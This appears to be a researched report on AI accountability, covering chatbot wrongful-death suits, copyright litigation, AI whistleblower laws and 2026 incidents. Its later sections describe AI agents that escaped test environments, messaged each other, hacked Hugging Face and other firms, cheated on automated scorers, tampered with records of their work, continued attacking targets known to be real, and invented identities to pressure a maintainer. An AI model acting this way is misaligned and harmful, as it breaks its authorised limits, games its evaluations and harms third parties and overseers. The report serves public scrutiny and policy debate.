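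Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected this and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the case and several others, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. As a result, no court decided whether the companies were responsible for Sewell's death.

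Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself that April. They allege that ChatGPT cut him off from the people who loved him and acted as his "suicide coach". Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), names Altman personally, along with unidentified employees and investors, and accuses them of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Adam's misuse of the product. The case was still open in March 2026, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. In February, a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against the company in California and put them on hold until a trial judge was appointed, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

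These families acted because of what had happened to their children, without needing a theory of superintelligence. Character.AI defended itself by appealing to free speech, and OpenAI by pointing to the user. Both are older defences that don't depend on a machine acting by itself. Their use here is evidence against the view that AI companies usually avoid blame by talking about rogue AI.

### Copyright

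Copyright owners have exposed a different kind of alleged misconduct, the use of their work to train models without permission. In January 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks AI litigation, counted 17 or 18 copyright suits against OpenAI in the United States alone. In the main group of cases, both sides were still preparing to ask the judge to rule without a trial, and the last written arguments were due in October. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI may still win.

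People who sue over copyright want control of their work or payment for it. The four researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots" also complained of mass data theft in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. Extinction warnings may have kept this subject off some front pages, but they did not stop copyright owners from going to court. Copyright infringement is unusually easy to pursue because a publisher has lawyers and can identify its own books, whereas a jobseeker rejected by a biased program may never learn that the program existed.

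### Did people worried about catastrophe help?

Safety researchers clearly helped expose misconduct at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left. After the scandal over these agreements, the Right to Warn group called on all AI companies to let employees criticize them over risks, and Senator Chuck Grassley cited the group's letter when he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for records. By contrast, published accounts of the Meta and Character.AI cases credit reporters, parents and lawyers. A critic could take this as a sign that safety researchers were focused on other problems.

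A simpler explanation is that insiders expose what they can see. Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not on Meta's companion chatbots. Better evidence of neglect would be a safety researcher at Meta or Character.AI who knew about the conversations with children and set them aside to work on runaway AI. These accounts describe no such person, though an account based on one leaked document could easily miss one.

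The Right to Warn letter lists inequality and misinformation among its risks, but not child safety, copyright or the treatment of people who label training data. Its four demands cover only "risk-related" concerns, so a company could accept them all and still forbid former staff to talk about unpaid wages. The signatories did not try to protect people who report these problems, though they did not play the problems down.

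Later work was broader. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two nonprofit watchdogs gathered legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts of OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risks, endorsed the federal whistleblower bill together with two organisations that support whistleblowers of every kind. The Seismic Foundation, which is also concerned about catastrophe, advised campaigners to talk about chatbots and teenage suicide. There is less evidence about what the largest safety funders did. Their grants to think tanks show what they thought important, but not whether they turned away anyone who brought them evidence about chatbots and children.

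### Who can now report what

Legislators responded to the OpenAI scandal in two ways. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), described earlier, also protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would cover far more people and more kinds of wrongdoing.

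| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still pending in November 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers they can report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security that the company has failed to address |
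| Lawbreaking they can report | Breaches of SB 53 | Any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI |
| Security lapses | No separate category | Lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says SB 53 bars companies from using contracts or internal rules to stop these employees from making such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, says these developers must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send company officers and directors quarterly summaries. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025), who had been the press contact for the law firm behind the securities complaint, credited the law with giving staff a secure channel and requiring employers to tell them their rights.

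Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill sets no such threshold. It uses a standard that has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe before those employees may speak. The bill would also ban contracts that commit people to private arbitration before a dispute arises. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill would give people six years to make a claim but no reward for reporting. It also says the bill covers contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a later version, which senators proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

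Most of the ordinary misconduct in this record would fall outside SB 53. An engineer who objected to Meta's rules on children would have to show that the rules posed a risk of mass casualties, and would be protected only if the job included assessing critical safety risks. The same requirements would apply to an employee who discovered that a company had trained a model on stolen books. The federal bill would probably help both, because the engineer could call the rules a substantial danger to children's health, and copyright infringement violates federal law.

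In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if her account is true and SB 53 had applied to her job, the law might not have protected her, because her reported concerns were about children, not mass casualties.

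The catastrophe threshold can also exclude reports about rogue AI. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had known in advance that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test, as they did in July 2026. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected the employee for warning the government, because protections for private-sector staff mostly apply only to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. SB 53 would have helped only if the employee could plausibly argue that the danger was catastrophic, and the incident hurt nobody. The employee could argue that the same agents might have done much worse, but relying on that argument would be a legal risk.

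Other laws fill some of the gaps. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of publicly traded companies may have protection if they report securities fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules. This could help someone at Meta or Google who reports that the company misled investors, but not someone who reports only that it treated users badly. Most states protect people who report a breach of the law, but neither protection is much use to someone reporting a lawful product that harms people.

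Rules written around catastrophic risk do leave people who report ordinary misconduct exposed, and critics of SB 53 have a good case on this point. But the law is weaker evidence that concern about rogue AI distracts from such misconduct, because it added protection without repealing any. The broader federal bill grew partly out of the same scandal. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, justifies the bill by citing AI companies' severance and secrecy agreements, which people afraid of catastrophic AI had done much to expose. If Congress passes the bill, those people will have helped to protect employees who report copyright theft and unsafe toys. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it had not become law by early November.

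### The cases side by side

| Case | Type of misconduct | Who brought it to light | What moved them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | Silencing staff | Former employees and a reporter | Fear of catastrophic AI for Kokotajlo; unknown for the anonymous sources | OpenAI apologised and removed the clause |
| Securities complaint against OpenAI (2024) | Alleged illegal secrecy agreements | Anonymous whistleblowers | Risks from "irresponsible deployment" | Allegation; a senator demanded records |
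| Right to Warn letter (2024) | Alleged silencing of staff at several companies | 13 current and former employees | A range of risks, from inequality to extinction | Senators later proposed a federal law |
| Dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive (2026) | Alleged retaliation | Press reports | Her reported concerns included child safety | OpenAI denies retaliation |
| Meta's chatbot rules (2025) | Approving behaviour unsafe for children | A reporter with an internal document | Unknown for the leaker | Meta confirmed the document and removed passages |
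| Death of Sewell Setzer (2024) | Alleged negligence and unsafe design | His mother, through a lawsuit | Her son's death | Settlement in principle, no admission |
| Death of Adam Raine (2025) | Alleged negligence and unsafe design | His parents, through a lawsuit | Their son's death | Open in March 2026; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Training on copyrighted work | Alleged infringement | Copyright owners, through lawsuits | Control of their work and payment | Undecided in January 2026 |

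This table shouldn't be turned into a percentage, because the result depends on how the cases are counted. If we attribute the top three rows to people worried about catastrophe, they account for three of the eight cases, or 38%. But those three involve the same company within two months, and Kokotajlo took part in at least two of them. Counting them as one case gives one of six, or 17%. Keeping them separate and also counting 17 copyright suits individually gives three of 24, or 13%.

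The table also includes only well-known cases. It can't include misconduct that nobody reported, and secrecy agreements are meant to prevent such reports. OpenAI's clause had been in place for about five years before Vox wrote about it, and an effective clause at another company might still be secret. To estimate how often people who fear rogue AI expose or overlook misconduct, a researcher would need to ask a sample of employees who had seen misconduct, whether or not they spoke up, what they had feared at the time.

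## Whether "rogue AI" excused the companies in 2026

Two state attorneys general pursued AI companies in November 2026, though one rejected talk of "rogue AI" and the other used the term. California's Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blaming a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Two days later, Arizona's Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*.

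So calling the AI "rogue" has not prevented investigations. Whether the term is a fair description or an excuse depends partly on what the companies' staff did.

### What OpenAI's agents did and what its staff decided

The break-in began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives dates for both the agents' actions and the staff's responses:

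| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on a shared software server and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | On-call staff traced an alarm to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, closed some of the routes out, and resumed testing on 7 July |
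| 8–13 July | Found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 17–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether OpenAI's data was affected, realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced it the next day |

Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue in June and chose to restart testing on 7 July, two days after finding that someone or something had taken over the server. They had reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. They treated the problem as a software flaw to fix, and within days the agents had found another.

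OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the improvised message board or see why it mattered. But an internal team had seen it in May, and the staff who answered the June alarm had linked that activity to the board. This looks like an ordinary failure to pass information to them.

Switching off safeguards is easier to defend, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But OpenAI also ran the test without the automatic review system it uses in its products, and later found that this system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A monitor that only alerted staff might not have spoiled the measurement.

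### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

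Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the test's developers had not realised that some of the flaws couldn't be exploited. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers anyway. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers and disqualify them. As far as METR understands, the scorer made no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to copy. On either account, they were cheating on a test, which is very different from planning to escape human control permanently.

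METR could study the agents much better than it could study the company. The agreed scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to change, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

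As a result, nearly all the independent evidence is about what the agents did, while most of the evidence about staff decisions comes from OpenAI. This seems to me a more serious problem for accountability than any headline.

or at least than any headline about an agent on the loose.

In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader faulted OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted the kind of access that America's transport safety board gets after a crash. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause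 investigations*. They would therefore cover at least some of the company's own choices.

### Anthropic and the others

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows clear human errors. The company's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until late July.

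The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026.
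- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

More incidents emerged in the following months. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) relays reports that an Anthropic model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police, and that the company's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes Meta's announcement that one of its agents "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Common Dreams reports that Google admitted its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Townhall (2026) quotes a question from a September conference which said that OpenAI had told Australia an agent had hacked a government health portal.

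These short statements describe what the software did. They omit who had given it access, who was supposed to be watching it, and how long the company waited before telling anyone, so readers can't tell from them how much of the blame belongs to staff.

### The case that "rogue" is an excuse

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues that the way these agents work explains the hacks, without any need to assume rebellion. A program sends a language model a description of a task, carries out whatever step the model suggests, sends back the result to get the next step, and repeats this for hours or days. Language models produce plausible text, and stealing the answers can be as plausible a next step as solving the problem. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. Nobody would say the dog had gone rogue if it jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars.

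He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give such a system hacking tools and leave it running for days without trying to monitor it. He also suspects companies would rather have the public "scared instead of angry".

Newport is wrong about the monitoring, but OpenAI's staff looked into the June alarm and let the test go on, which is hardly better. His explanation also leaves out the fact that most implicates the company, which is that it had unintentionally helped teach its models to cheat. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced these models, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the answer and got full credit.

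One of Newport's readers replied that people who worry about rogue AI have always described a machine that pursues its assigned task and ignores everything nobody thought to specify. This seems right. Newport gives good reasons not to call the agents devious, but an agent can be dangerous without being devious.

Others object mainly to the vocabulary. In *‘Going rogue’*, published in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) complains that AI models are now said to "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" when they make mistakes. He thinks this language is convenient for the companies, and quotes Kate Crawford, who co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* comment, on "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business client and user can each blame another. Houser's "accountability sink" is much the same idea.

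The shell game describes the Hugging Face case poorly, because OpenAI designed the models, ran them and set their tasks. It fits Anthropic's incidents better, since two companies had each failed to check whether the test was connected to the internet. It also fits a case that Ahmed describes, in which Anthropic had built the model, Mythos, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing agents that ran on it. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

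Companies don't always encourage dramatic accounts of rogue AI, either. Chan's Fortune article, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), presented the incidents as a prison break. Anthropic had said that its models went through an open path and never deliberately tried to escape, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a story about a badly configured test to one about a disobedient product. The excuse argument usually assumes that a company will always want to blame its AI, but Anthropic put more of the blame on operations than on its models.

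### Were the agents following instructions?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has gone further than any of these critics. Asked about the Australian portal at the September conference, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but the logs showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared AI to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should face the consequences.

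In the remarks that Townhall quotes, Ferguson didn't specify whose logs he meant. His description is roughly right for Anthropic, which prompted the models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine, without setting limits on where to look. Anthropic concluded that the models "did what their evaluation asked". But Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real, which nobody had asked it to do.

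He is mostly wrong about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit particular flaws in particular software. It had not told them to contact each other, break into a third company or tamper with the records of their own work. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent declined to take part because it judged the plan malicious. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This description is convenient for OpenAI, but METR's reading of the transcripts supports it.

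Newport thinks the agents were unpredictable and Ferguson thinks they were obedient, but both hold the companies responsible, so that conclusion doesn't depend on Ferguson's account of the facts. If Ferguson were right, OpenAI would arguably be in more trouble, because an instruction to hack Hugging Face would be evidence that someone intended the hack.

### Why "it went rogue" can count against a company

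People who take rogue AI seriously can reasonably reply that they are not excusing the companies. If agents do things that nobody authorised, that is an important finding, and anyone who knows it has a duty to take more care. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". A company that keeps running such agents after that warning would have little basis for claiming surprise if it happened again.

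Lawyers would put this in terms of foreseeability. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* told clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did mean that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". For OpenAI, the relevant date is earlier, because its staff had seen agents get around controls in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

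Bonta's suit also notes that OpenAI itself had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These general warnings don't prove that OpenAI should have expected this particular break-in, but they make it harder to argue that nobody could have imagined one. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This is the closest OpenAI has come to using rogue AI as a defence, but it may not help much, because a careful laboratory would prepare for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

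### What the law requires

A California law, AB 316, already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Les Leopold explains in Common Dreams that this doesn't make a company automatically liable, because it can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that others share the fault. OpenAI, for example, could point out that its agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own software and used passwords and access keys that other people had left exposed online.

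Criminal law is more favourable to the companies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge software, so they would have to show that a person or the company had that intent or knowledge. By early July OpenAI's staff knew that agents had broken into an internal server, but that doesn't show they knew the agents would enter Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

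Here the agents' independence does protect the company, whatever words newspapers use. Leopold wants legislators to close the gap so that executives face prosecution for what their systems do.

The difference between these two is the difference between negligence and strict liability. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and causes harm it should have foreseen. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some defective products and unusually dangerous activities, a company can be liable no matter how careful it was. The June alarm would be central to a negligence case against OpenAI but almost irrelevant under strict liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that pleads both, though the suit concerns ChatGPT, not the hacks.

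Courts have yet to work out how most of this applies to AI. In *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, McCabe describes an unlikely coalition that wants AI companies held legally responsible "when their systems go rogue", so some people evidently connect that phrase with demands for liability.

### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to organise such cases without deciding whether a machine can think or act for itself. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He traces harm back through five layers of human choice, which can be applied to the two best-documented cases:

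| Layer | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Passing a hacking test | Finding a hidden piece of information |
| Training | Sometimes rewarded cheating | Left one model willing to go to lengths Anthropic later criticised |
| Deployment | Safeguards off, and a shared server that offered a way out | Safeguards off, and an internet connection nobody had checked |
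| User's instructions | Included tasks that were impossible to complete | Told the models they were offline and set no limits on where to look |
| Continuing care | Let the test run after an alarm, then restarted testing | Missed the incidents for up to three months |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. In both cases, the user was the company itself or its testing partner. That rules out the defence OpenAI used after Adam Raine's death, that the user had misused the product.

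Hilbert admits that his scheme would be hard to enforce. Several companies may share responsibility for a system, later changes can alter how it behaves, lawsuits take years, and outsiders often can't get the evidence. To address the lack of evidence, he proposes presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. That presumption would have changed the dispute in California, where the state complains that it can't get the records it needs.

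### Investigations and lawsuits up to the end of November

State officials acted first. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. Alabama sent a subpoena the same month, Axios reported.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry became public on 30 September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before. According to Infobae, the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and on 26 October it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. It had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell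 shares to the public, warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change the design of its models.

Ferguson also co-chairs a federal task force that has ordered AI companies to report security incidents immediately. Congress has been slower to act. A Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry into the hack, as Nguyen and colleagues noted, but the main legal test so far is California's.

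Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports two allegations beyond the July attack. The first is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators there were more than 80. The second is that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. If this is true, it is harder to excuse than anything that happened in June. No court has tested any of these claims, and the figure of 80 doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

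The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the material the company handed over included "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

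California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count the violations differently and reach a much higher total. The state is also asking for an order that would force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which probably matters more to the company than the penalties.

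### Did the alarm help or hurt the companies?

Official scrutiny of AI companies rose sharply after July. Alarm over rogue agents may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from officials' response to a serious hack. It is hard to find an official who accepted an agent's autonomy as a reason to leave its developer alone. The companies have made more modest gains. OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders examined the incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used their own caution to argue for industry rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November their leaders renewed their calls for tighter guardrails, citing their own decisions to pause models that did not meet safety standards.

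The hacks do not seem to have drawn officials away from complaints about chatbots. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, accusing it of concealing ChatGPT's dangers and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, when rogue agents were widely in the news, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. The Federal Trade Commission's demands, sent the same day, covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of security incidents. An inquiry that began with runaway agents could therefore uncover unrelated misconduct.

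In a year of headlines about AI agents acting by themselves, the danger of people misusing AI still got an official's attention. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that a federal watchdog got four leading chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks in a test requested by Senator Maggie Hassan, who plans hearings in the new Congress.

California is a possible counterexample, because Bonta sued over hacking in November 2026 but had taken a milder line on chatbots. The break-in can't explain that milder line, though, because he took it ten months before the break-in happened. Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to concerns about children and chatbots. However, none of these cases concerns biased hiring software or the use of copyrighted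 books, and a state legal department that spent the autumn on OpenAI's agents may have had less time for either.
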